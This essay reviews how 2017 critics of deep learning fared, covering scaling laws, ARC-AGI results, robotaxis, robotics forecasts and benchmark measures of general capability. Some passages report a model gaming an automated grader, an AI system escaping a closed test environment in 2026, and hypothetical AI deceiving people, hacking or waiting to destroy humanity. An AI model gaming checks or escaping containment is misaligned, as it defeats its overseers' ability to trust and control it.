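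These numbers gave some support to both sides. Improvement was predictable, so companies could justify spending on larger models, but each step cost far more than the last. The law is a curve fitted to data, not a theorem. It also covers only the loss, so nobody could use it to calculate how low the loss must go before a model can write a program.

DeepMind revised the 2020 formula in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla. As *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains, the two formulas divide a fixed computing budget differently between parameters and training text. With ten times the computing power, a developer following the 2020 formula would train a model about 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as much text. A developer following the 2022 formula would increase both about 3.2 times. After Chinchilla, developers trained their models on much more text.

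GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, was the first famous test. It had 175 billion parameters, compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion, and by the 2020 formula that difference should lower the loss by about 30%. If the loss started at 3, the typical probability of the right token would rise from 5% to about 12%. Despite this seemingly modest improvement, GPT-3 could do a new task after reading a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) reported that it always got two-digit additions right, though no one had trained it specifically for arithmetic, while a version with 13 billion parameters got only about half of them. But GPT-3 got only about 80% of three-digit additions right and about a quarter of four-digit ones. A system that had learned the method would not get so much worse with longer numbers, so GPT-3 was still a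 fair illustration of what Chollet meant.

Developers then changed the training as well as the size. GPT-3 continued a text and often did not do what the user wanted. To improve this, OpenAI had people write good answers and rank the model's own, then used reinforcement learning to train the model to give answers that people would rank highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) found that raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

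In 2024 OpenAI went further with o1, which it trained by reinforcement learning and which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad team, against 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. The results improved with more reinforcement learning and with more time to work on an answer. By then "scaling" included both, whereas in 2017 Chollet had meant more layers and more training data.

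The latest addition is the agent, a model run inside a program that lets it use tools. It can write code, run it, read the error message and keep trying for hours.

The smoothness in Chollet's argument applies to a single pass through the network. After each pass, the system picks one token, which is a discrete choice, and feeds it back in for the next pass. The whole process is therefore a loop with a written memory. Chollet wrote in 2017 that networks that repeat a step have slightly fewer limits, and he hoped that later ones would get "if" branches and disk storage. Agents have all of these because they write and run ordinary programs. A network can write programs even though most programs can't be expressed as a network.

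### Trying the 2017 examples again

Chollet's claim about programming has failed. Coding agents now turn plain English descriptions into working software, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) includes games and circuit boards among its samples. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes a harder project. Sixteen copies of the company's Claude model, working mostly unattended, wrote a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine code) of about 100,000 lines. It could compile Linux, and the computing cost about $20,000.

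A defender of Chollet could point out that the new compiler relied on an existing one for a few steps, and that late in the project, repairs often broke features that had worked. Public code also includes many C compilers, so the task was not far from the training data. And Carlini steered the agents with excellent tests, which most product managers don't supply. Marcus has set a stricter standard in a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. One of its ten tasks is to reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a plain-language specification. In September 2026 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had done any of the ten.

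But Chollet said that a model could not be trained to produce the code at all, even with millions of examples, not just that the code would have bugs. He might still be right on the narrowest reading, that a network trained only on pairs of descriptions and codebases would fail on a large product if it had to answer in one go. Nobody builds systems like that, so that version of the claim has little practical interest.

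Understanding what a task requires may now be harder for these systems than carrying it out. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that OpenAI's newest model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He also found that it was good at scoring well with an automated grader in ways that might not match the user's intent.

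Several of Marcus's examples are out of date in the same way. He wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition. His example was an invented word, "schmister", for a sister aged between 10 and 21. Chatbots now use a made-up word correctly after one definition. They also answer the commonsense questions he listed, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, which as far as he knew nobody had tried with deep learning. His concerns about data, trust and transparency have held up better. A child hears far fewer words than a language model is trained on, and developers can't fully explain how their models reach an answer.

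Models have far exceeded the limit that some people read into Ng's rule, since METR now measures their time horizons in hours. The rule has held up less well as a promise of what AI could do. Most people can read an analog clock at a glance, but a leading model was still unreliable at it in 2026.

### Chollet's own test

In 2019 Chollet published a set of puzzles meant to separate reasoning from memory. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, "before" and "after", and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People find most of them easy. The puzzles used for scoring are kept off the internet, so a model can't have memorised the answers. Chollet later co-founded ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests and has twice replaced them with harder versions.

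This is the clearest test of the 2017 argument because the critic designed it himself, before the models that beat it existed.

| Test | Early result | Result in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | GPT-3, 0% | GPT-6.2 Astra, 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | o3, 3% in May 2025 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026), standard setup | frontier models, under 1% in March 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 70.3% |
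| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | GPT-6 Astra, 99.9% in September 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 100% |

For four years Chollet looked right, as models grew enormously but the score on ARC-AGI-1 rose only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a successor to o1, scored 75.7%. With 172 times as much computation it scored 87.5%, roughly halving the share of puzzles it got wrong, so returns diminish here too. Chollet said that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3". OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, as the rules allowed.

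Chollet predicted at the same time that o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, even with heavy computation, while a smart person would score over 95%. o3 scored 3%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 contest, which limits the hardware that systems run on, scored 24%. A year later the winning entry scored 91.25%, and the leading companies' models had passed 90%.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that the ARC Prize team studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 in spring 2026, and that both models scored below 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra was using fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

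The 100% score came from a setup that differs from the standard one mostly in memory. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses older material when the record grows too long, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). OpenAI had argued for these settings in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With them, its GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

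Neither setup tells the model the rules of a game. The adapted run is arguably the fairer comparison with people, who also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The standard run is better for comparing companies, because every model gets the same software. Faisal reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard run with 81.2%. The 30-point gap shows how much an agent's performance depends on the program around the model.

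The amount of reasoning a model does also affects its score. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at the highest, using the same trained network. The highest setting also cost less overall because the model needed fewer moves.

These scores may not prove general reasoning, because once a test is public, developers can produce thousands of similar puzzles and train on them. This is the "dense sampling" that Chollet said a network needs. The winners of the 2025 contest relied heavily on synthetic puzzles. The AI company Poetiq has noted that many models do worse on unpublished puzzles than on published ones, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. Models have also started close to zero on every new version, as one would expect from Chollet's argument.

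However, scores have climbed from near zero faster on each new version of ARC-AGI, taking about five years on the first, a little over one on the second and less than six months on the third. Practice on similar puzzles can't easily explain all of this speedup, since the games of ARC-AGI-3 differ from one another and from the older grids. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. The scores in its first week will be more informative than those a year later, after developers have had time to practise.

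### Did scaling do it?

Chollet replies that the models improved because developers stopped relying on scale. In the summary of a 2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, he wrote that "large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization". Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. His main evidence is GPT-4.5, which was much larger than its predecessors but reached only about 10% on ARC-AGI-1 and 0% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*. He credits the later gains to "test-time adaptation", meaning methods that let a system adjust to a new problem while working on it. He described o3 as searching through possible chains of reasoning, guided by a neural network, but said he was speculating about how it worked.

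Others at his foundation agree that reasoning systems were something new. ARC Prize (2025) ranked them "on par with the invention of LLMs" in its review of that year's contest, but said that general AI would need more ideas.

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote the rules of each game as compact logical statements in its own shorthand and used them to plan. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus called this "extraordinarily vindicating", since he had long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world. He has a point about what good reasoning requires, but he had expected engineers to need to add other tools to deep learning, and here a trained network seems to have produced the symbols itself. OpenAI credits advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and hasn't described any separate symbolic part. Marcus noted that outsiders don't know how the system works,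 so this interpretation could change.

Purely symbolic programs do less well. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), built one with no neural network that scored 13% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, for a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. Combined with the neural system that won in 2025, it scored about 32%, better than either alone. That favours Marcus's idea of mixing methods, at least where computing power is scarce, though the largest companies' models score three times as high.

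The reply is partly right. Pretraining alone did not beat the ARC tests, and the gains came when developers added reinforcement learning, long reasoning and memory. So Chollet's claim that more layers and more data would not be enough has held up so far on the test he chose. The claim would be hard to prove in general, because companies don't publish what their largest models can do after pretraining alone.

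But Chollet's stronger claim, that reasoning and programming are out of reach for deep learning models, has failed. The claim covers the newer systems too. He included reinforcement learning in his list of methods with the same limits, and the reasoning models are still large networks whose parameters developers adjust by gradient descent, the method he said could not be the whole story. His companion post was more accurate about what future systems would do than about how people would build them. He expected models to combine pattern recognition with search, memory and programs, as agents now do. But he also thought that generating networks with built-in programming features would be much more practical than generating source code directly, and the opposite happened.

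Marcus's suggestion that deep learning was nearing a wall failed too, though he had hedged it. It is still unclear whether he was right that deep learning needs supplementing before it can produce general AI, and many researchers shared that view as late as 2025. In a survey of 475 people, most of them academics, for the *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, about 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI. They answered before ARC-AGI-2 was released, and the question didn't specify whether "current approaches" included reasoning models, which were only a few months old. The evidence since then mostly supports them if they meant pretraining, but weakens their case if they meant everything that AI companies now scale, although no system is yet general enough to refute it.

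Chollet has become more optimistic. In 2025 he shortened his estimate of the time until general AI from about ten years to about five, and he now expects it around 2030. In January 2025 he had already conceded that passing ARC-AGI-1 took "non-zero fluid intelligence", his term for the ability to handle the unfamiliar. His standard is still demanding. ARC Prize defines general AI as the ability to acquire any skill that a person can, as efficiently as a person can. A model that must train on a large part of the internet before it learns anything else may take longer to meet the efficiency requirement than the skill requirement.

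## Were the critics right that physical tasks would take much longer?

Chollet and Marcus made arguments about what software could learn. Rodney Brooks shared some of their doubts about deep learning, but he has spent his career building robots, and many of his most testable claims concern machines that move among people. He also published a long list of predictions with dates and has scored them every year since, which few of the other critics did.

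### Performance, competence and slow deployment

In his September 2017 essay *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, Brooks complained of "hysteria" about how powerful AI would become and what it would do to jobs. He blamed mistaken predictions for fears of mass unemployment, the singularity, and AI with alien values that might try to destroy us, according to Business Process Incubator's repost, *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*. He gave seven reasons why people make such predictions, two of which explain most of his later forecasts.

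People confuse performance with competence. When a person does one task well, we can guess what else that person can do, and we wrongly make the same guess about machines. Brooks made this point in 2015 about estimates of AI's promise and danger. He later saw an example the first time he used ChatGPT, when it gave him detailed instructions for adapting a compiler to a new Apple chip, but the library calls in them did not exist.

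Brooks also argues that deployment takes far longer than people expect once a demonstration has succeeded. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, published in August 2026, he estimates that a research idea needs ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Even software, which costs nothing to copy, typically needs twenty years or more to spread, and a technology needs over fifty to reshape the economy. Self-driving cars are one of his examples. He first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich in 1987, and he rode in a forerunner of today's robotaxis in 2012.

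### The predictions

On 1 January 2018, Brooks set out forecasts for self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight in *My Dated Predictions*. His phrase "no earlier than" a year means the event will not happen before then, "by" a year means it will have happened by then, and "not in my lifetime" means not before 2050, when he will have just turned 95. He promised to review the forecasts every New Year's Day until 2050.

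Brooks's latest annual review is *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026). In July he shortened the tables and judged seven more forecasts before their dates had arrived, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. The verdicts below sometimes differ from his.

| Prediction | Date | Late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | 14 cities in September | Very likely to hold |
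| Driverless taxis with any pick-up and drop-off point in one major US city | No earlier than 2032 | Close to this in San Francisco since about 2024 | Failed on an ordinary reading |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | No earlier than 2030, by 2040 | Not available | Undecided |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Lab demonstration no earlier than 2026, expensive product 2030, affordable product 2035 | No demonstration that Brooks accepts | First date held, others undecided |
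| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | No earlier than 2028 | A few single-task laboratory demonstrations | Very likely to hold |
| A robot that takes a package from the vehicle to inside the front door | Lab demonstration no earlier than 2025, deployment 2028 | No plausible demonstration | First date held, second very likely to hold |
| A conversational agent with long-term context that doesn't fall into obvious patterns | Lab demonstration no earlier than 2023, deployment 2025 | Chatbots with some memory | Roughly right |
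| Popular press stories that the era of deep learning is over | By 2020 | Deep learning still dominant | Right at most about the stories |
| An agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | No earlier than 2023, by 2027 | Brooks counts LLMs | Undecided |

### Driverless taxis

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, served five US cities at the end of 2025. Brooks expected it to reach ten in 2026 and argued that it could not then reach fifty in a single year. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that the service was open to the public in 14 cities in September, more than Brooks expected. But Waymo would need 36 more by the end of 2027 to prove him wrong about fifty, and its newest services are small. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reports Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San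 Francisco but only dozens in Denver.

Growth has also been uneven. Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents and began to return to them at the end of July. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that September was Waymo's busiest month in California, with 1.5 million rides, but that rides for the quarter fell 3% from the previous one. The cars had no rider aboard for 47.9% of their miles.

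Brooks's forecast about driverless taxis has held up less well. He predicted that no service would offer arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a restricted part of one city. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date, but he did not accept that he had been too pessimistic. At about that time he had added a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have arrived early but differ from what their promoters promised. Waymo is his leading example, because remote staff help its cars, and he says he wants "to claim accuracy" in such cases.

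In January 2026 Brooks repeated his belief that remote staff step in to help self-driving cars every few miles. The California data that Hubbard analysed show 4.9 remote assistance stops per 1,000 miles, or about one every 200 miles. That figure may leave out advice to moving cars, but Waymo's staffing also suggests that Brooks greatly overestimated how often staff step in. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reported about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time, for 3,000 cars driving over four million miles a week. If the cars needed help every three miles, each agent would get a request about every half-minute, compared with fewer than two an hour at the California rate.

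The cars still depend on people. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's staff could not keep up with the cars' requests to confirm what to do at dead traffic lights, and stationary cars blocked junctions. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), Senator Ed Markey asked the road safety regulator to investigate the industry's use of remote staff.

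Even so, most people would call a taxi driverless if nobody is in the driver's seat and it requests advice every 200 miles. In July 2026 Brooks agreed to count such services towards the fifty-cities forecast, which looked likely to hold whether or not he counted them. Under the same rule, the 2032 forecast would have failed. His better defence is that forecast's word "arbitrary", since Waymo's cars often choose where to stop. He reported in August that one had left him somewhere other than his house, even though he spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support.

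Brooks may also have dismissed Tesla too soon. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* (2025), he named Waymo and Amazon's Zoox as the companies that would decide whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States, and wrote, "No one else matters." Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, reported that by October 2026 Tesla's cars were driving 438,000 miles a week in Austin with no safety monitor aboard, slightly more than Waymo had averaged there in the spring. Waymo still drove about seven times as far nationally. The prediction runs until 2036 and is still undecided, but it looks weaker than it did a year ago.

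### Robots

Brooks's forecasts about robots have held up better. His 2017 essay attacked claims that automation would end more than 90% of the jobs in several kinds of on-site work. He said there had been no realistic demonstrations of robots doing that work. In July 2026 he still knew of no robot that could reliably do any of the tasks on his elder care list, such as getting a person out of bed. Food delivery robots need someone to load them, a customer to unload them and a remote operator in case of trouble.

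Brooks thinks the main difficulty is controlling force. A carer supporting someone feels their weight shift and adjusts. He argues that companies ignore these forces when they train their robots, for example by having them learn hand movements from video. He also estimates that the danger a walking humanoid poses to people nearby rises with roughly the cube of its weight. Makers can reduce the danger by building lighter robots, but a light robot can't hold up an elderly person. Suction grippers have improved much more than robot hands because a soft cup moulds itself to the object and so needs little control.

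Brooks is an interested party, since his company Robust.AI makes wheeled warehouse robots. He also decides which demonstrations count. For example, he excludes small four-legged robots that can scramble over obstacles because he considers them unsafe around children and useless for household tasks.

But leaders of humanoid robot companies, who have the opposite interest, largely agree with Brooks. He quotes a *Wall Street Journal* article from December 2025 in which they tried to lower expectations. An executive at Agility Robotics said the company was still trying to work out how to make a humanoid that does useful work. The head of Weave Robotics compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed hand-held computer. These remarks are a year old, so they can't rule out a recent breakthrough. The researchers surveyed in 2016 made the kind of mistake Brooks complained about. They were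 too optimistic about laundry-folding robots and far too pessimistic about machine proofs.

### Software

Brooks has been less reliable about software. In January 2024 he warned that another AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest, might be "just around the corner", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024). Almost three years later, it has not come. He also wrote, in a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), that the world was "not on the verge" of eliminating coding as a job, or of replacing drivers, manual workers or scientists. All of these jobs still exist, but AI has taken over far more of the work of programmers and mathematicians than that of drivers.

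He may have judged his forecast for the conversational agent too harshly. In January 2026 he called it too optimistic, because a language model remembers only the text in front of it and would need some extra form of memory. But developers had already begun to add one, and since about 2025 leading chatbots have been able to draw on saved notes and earlier conversations. Their memory is patchy, and many people recognise their typical phrasing, but a deployment date of 2025 was about right.

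Brooks's forecast that the press would run stories saying the era of deep learning was over provides almost no evidence. Journalists did write about the limits of deep learning around 2020, so he may have been right about the stories. But the era was not over, and GPT-3 came out that year.

Brooks claims success for his forecast of a "next big thing" that would go "beyond deep learning", which he now says is LLMs. He had written that the idea would already be in published papers, and the paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, had appeared in June 2017. His timing was also good, since LLMs became the centre of attention in 2023. But LLMs are deep learning, and Brooks himself says they are built on the same kind of network with many more layers. A year before he settled on LLMs, he had thought the winner might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks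 with explicit rules. Something that goes beyond deep learning could still emerge by the end of 2027.

### Brooks as his own judge

A "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if something happens too soon. In Brooks's table for cars, 15 of the 18 rows have such a date, and only one of those also has a "by" date. For example, he predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027, and their share was below 8.5% in 2025. He now calls the prediction both "solid" and "probably wildly optimistic", so a forecast can count as correct even when the forecaster thinks he badly misjudged the pace. In an earlier scorecard, Brooks said he might recolour such predictions once they were years overdue.

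Rodney Brooks still deserves credit for his caution in 2018, because several of his predictions would have failed if executives had been right about self-driving cars. He keeps a list of twenty predictions that executives made about the cars up to 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true. His record is good evidence that physical technology spreads more slowly than its promoters say, but weak evidence about how many years that spread will take.

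### What slow robots imply about AI risk

Brooks's record supports the critics most clearly on manual jobs. It gives much less support to his claim that people have no reason to fear hostile AI, because many of the feared scenarios need only software. Without a body, an AI system could break into computers, deceive people or speed up AI research, and it could pay people to do physical work or trick them into it. The system that got out of a closed test environment at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 needed neither a robot nor deployment to customers to do so.

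When a reader suggested that generative AI might be shortening the usual cycles, Brooks replied that there was "no reason to assume that this time is different". Hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots within three years of ChatGPT's release, much faster than his twenty years. He could answer that companies take longer to reorganise their work around a tool than individuals take to try it, and he would probably be right. But slow adoption doesn't protect people from an AI system that can break into a company's computers whether or not the company has adopted it.

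Brooks's distinction between performance and competence is also a reason not to judge AI in general by how well robots do. A machine that can't climb a porch may still be good at hacking, just as one that can't climb it may be good at mathematics.

Slow progress in robotics offers protection against the most extreme scenario, in which AI wipes out humanity. An AI system that wanted to survive without people would need machines to run power stations, mine materials and make chips, and no such machines exist. Until they do, destroying humanity would also destroy the system's own means of survival. This is a reason to expect the worst outcome later than software progress alone would suggest. But slow robotics would not stop people from using AI to cause a disaster, or a system from doing great damage through carelessness, and a system that wanted to destroy humanity could wait until the machines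 existed.

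## Is intelligence a single quantity that machines could have more of?

A machine that proves theorems but can't climb a porch is hard to place on a single scale of intelligence. Kevin Kelly argued that no such scale exists, and that the fear of machines "smarter than humans" therefore rests on a mistake. *Call Them Artificial Aliens* (Kelly, 2015) described human thinking as "only one species of thinking". He made the full argument in April 2017 in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on his blog, The Technium, where he listed five assumptions behind the idea of an AI takeover and answered each with a claim of his own.

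| Assumption Kelly attacked | What he claimed instead |
|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless |
| AI will become general-purpose, like people | People don't have general-purpose minds, and AIs won't either |
| Engineers can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit attempts to copy human thought in other materials |
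| Intelligence can grow without limit | No dimension of intelligence is infinite |
| A superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

Most of Kelly's essay depends on the claim that intelligence is not a single dimension. He complained that Bostrom and others draw it as a line, with a small animal at one end and a genius at the other, as if it were loudness in decibels. He compared this to the old idea that evolution is a ladder with people at the top. He wrote that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but its other abilities are weak compared with ours.

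He also argued that no machine would lead on everything. Engineers always have to trade one quality against another, so a machine built to do everything would do each thing less well than a specialised one. He predicted that machines would beat people on many dimensions but that "no one entity will do all we do better".

Kelly expected AI to "touch and remake everything in our lives" by the end of the century, and he agreed that engineers should try to make it friendly. He also admitted that he could be wrong. He compared a superhuman AI to an asteroid strike, which deserves some preparation but shouldn't dominate policy.

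### Felten's reply

Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, replied later that year in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He pointed out that superintelligence could exist even if all five of Kelly's claims were true. It would not have to be human-like or unlimited, because it "only needs to outperform us".

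Felten used baseball as an example of an ability with several dimensions. A center fielder has to run, throw, judge pitches, and hit both accurately and hard. These are separate skills, but every major league center fielder is far better than Felten at all of them. It makes sense to say that they are better at the job, even though no single scale measures it.

To see how far this argument goes, suppose we score a person and two machines from 0 to 100 on four abilities, using invented numbers.

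| | Mathematics | Programming | Reading images | Dealing with people | Average, equal weights | Average, hospital weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 40 | 30 | 90 | 70 | 57.5 | 73 |
| Machine A | 95 | 95 | 60 | 50 | 75 | 64 |
| Machine B | 60 | 50 | 92 | 75 | 69.25 | 79.5 |

The hospital weights are 10% each for mathematics and programming, 50% for reading images and 30% for dealing with people. Machine B beats the person on every ability, so it has a higher total under any weights, provided none is negative. The four scales don't need comparable units. We could stretch the programming scores in any way that kept their order, and B would still have the higher total.

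Machine A is much better than the person at mathematics and programming and worse at the other two abilities. It comes out ahead when all four are weighted equally, but behind with the hospital weights. If mathematics and programming have the same weight as each other, and so do the other two abilities, A is ahead whenever mathematics and programming together get more than about 29% of the total. Whether A is smarter than the person therefore depends on what the comparison is for, so Kelly's objection holds for A but not for B.

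A reader of Felten's blog objected to the baseball example. We know which skills a center fielder needs, but there is no agreed list of the abilities that make up intelligence, and anyone can add another, such as remembering where acorns are buried. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence largely avoids this problem, because "practically every field" refers to things people already do and allows a few exceptions. Kelly's objection weakens Bostrom's picture of intelligence as a line more than it weakens his definition.

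Felten expected machines to surpass people gradually, on more and more dimensions, after a long period in which each was better at some things. He left open whether machine intelligence would remain a set of separate abilities or a single capability would come to outperform people at nearly everything.

### The common factor in benchmark scores

In 2017, AI was a collection of separate systems, each built for one task. Researchers can now give large language models hundreds of different tests and look for a single capability behind the scores. They borrow their methods from psychology. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a common factor, "general intelligence", to explain this.

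Researchers start with a grid of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the columns that captures the most variation between models. It then finds the next best sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Factor analysis, a related method, assumes that a few hidden abilities produce the scores. To decide how many components are real, researchers can run the same procedure on random numbers and keep only the components that are larger than those it produces by chance.

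In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors rather than one: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. These factors overlapped, with comprehension having a correlation of 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). The same review describes another study in which one general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in scores, alongside a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

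Other studies have found an even larger common factor. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), the first component explained nearly 80% of the variation among models that had only been pretrained. The second mostly reflected mathematics and coding, and the third programming. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (March 2026) reported that a single factor explained 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks.

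Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, got a lower figure in late 2025. In its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it was close to a plain average of the benchmark scores. The second component was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at working as agents but bad at vision and, oddly, at mathematics. The title calls it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's Claude models.

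These percentages aren't directly comparable, because each study chose its own models and tests. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflict between findings of one factor and three partly to tests that don't cover all the relevant abilities. The common factor also partly reflects when the models were released, because, as Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task. Similarly, if we gave school tests to children aged six to sixteen, the dominant factor in their results would mostly be age.

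Epoch's analysis offers two explanations for the common factor, which correspond to the two futures Felten described. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds. Epoch took the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

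If machines' abilities rise together only because developers work on each of them, Kelly would be right that intelligence is not a single quantity. Machines could still overtake people, because developers could raise every ability, one at a time, for as long as they had the money and the training data.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known use of the common factor is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks into one number for each model. The case for it is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across pairs drawn from 17 benchmarks. The median was still 0.68 for pairs from different categories, compared with 0.79 for pairs from the same category.

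Epoch estimates the index with item response theory, a method that education researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Each model *m* has a capability C, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty D and a slope α. Epoch AI gives the expected score as:

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. For example, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine learning problems, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. A model at 140 should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML, while a model at 150 should score 72% and 59%. Since the benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, Epoch can place a model from 2023 and one from 2026 on the same scale even if no benchmark covers both.

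The formula makes the strong assumption that a model with a higher index should do better on every benchmark, since every slope is positive. The index treats every pair of models like the person and Machine B in the example above. If one model is better at coding and another at vision, the index can only count the difference as noise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, presents this as a deliberate choice of the simplest possible statistical model. The assumption works quite well for language models, which developers train in similar ways for similar customers.

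The scores also have no natural unit. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a model at 150 is not 15% more intelligent than one at 130. This matters for Kelly's complaint that nobody could show AI doubling in power at regular intervals. A ten-point gain on the index multiplies a model's odds of success by about eight on ARC-AGI and by about two on WeirdML, so steady growth on the index is exponential growth in the odds. Whether intelligence is growing exponentially therefore depends on whether we measure it by the index or by the odds.

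Hours are a better unit because they have a true zero. METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that AI can complete, have been doubling every few months. Kelly wrote in 2017 that the experts he asked had no measure of this kind, and that he could find no evidence of regular doubling. There is now good evidence of this for software work, though task length isn't the same as intelligence.

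### People on the same scale

The single scale works much less well when it includes people as well as models. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, explains that most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, whereas many models do the opposite, so no single ranking can reproduce both results.

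The lab therefore modelled each test-taker as having four abilities and included nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. It estimated that by about 1 September 2026 the best models had passed every group on scientific knowledge and reasoning. On long tasks that require an agent, they were level with a skilled generalist. On "fluid intelligence", which mostly meant abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average person but not the experts. The estimates for the fourth ability, answering older question sets, were not very informative because nobody had run those tests on recent models.

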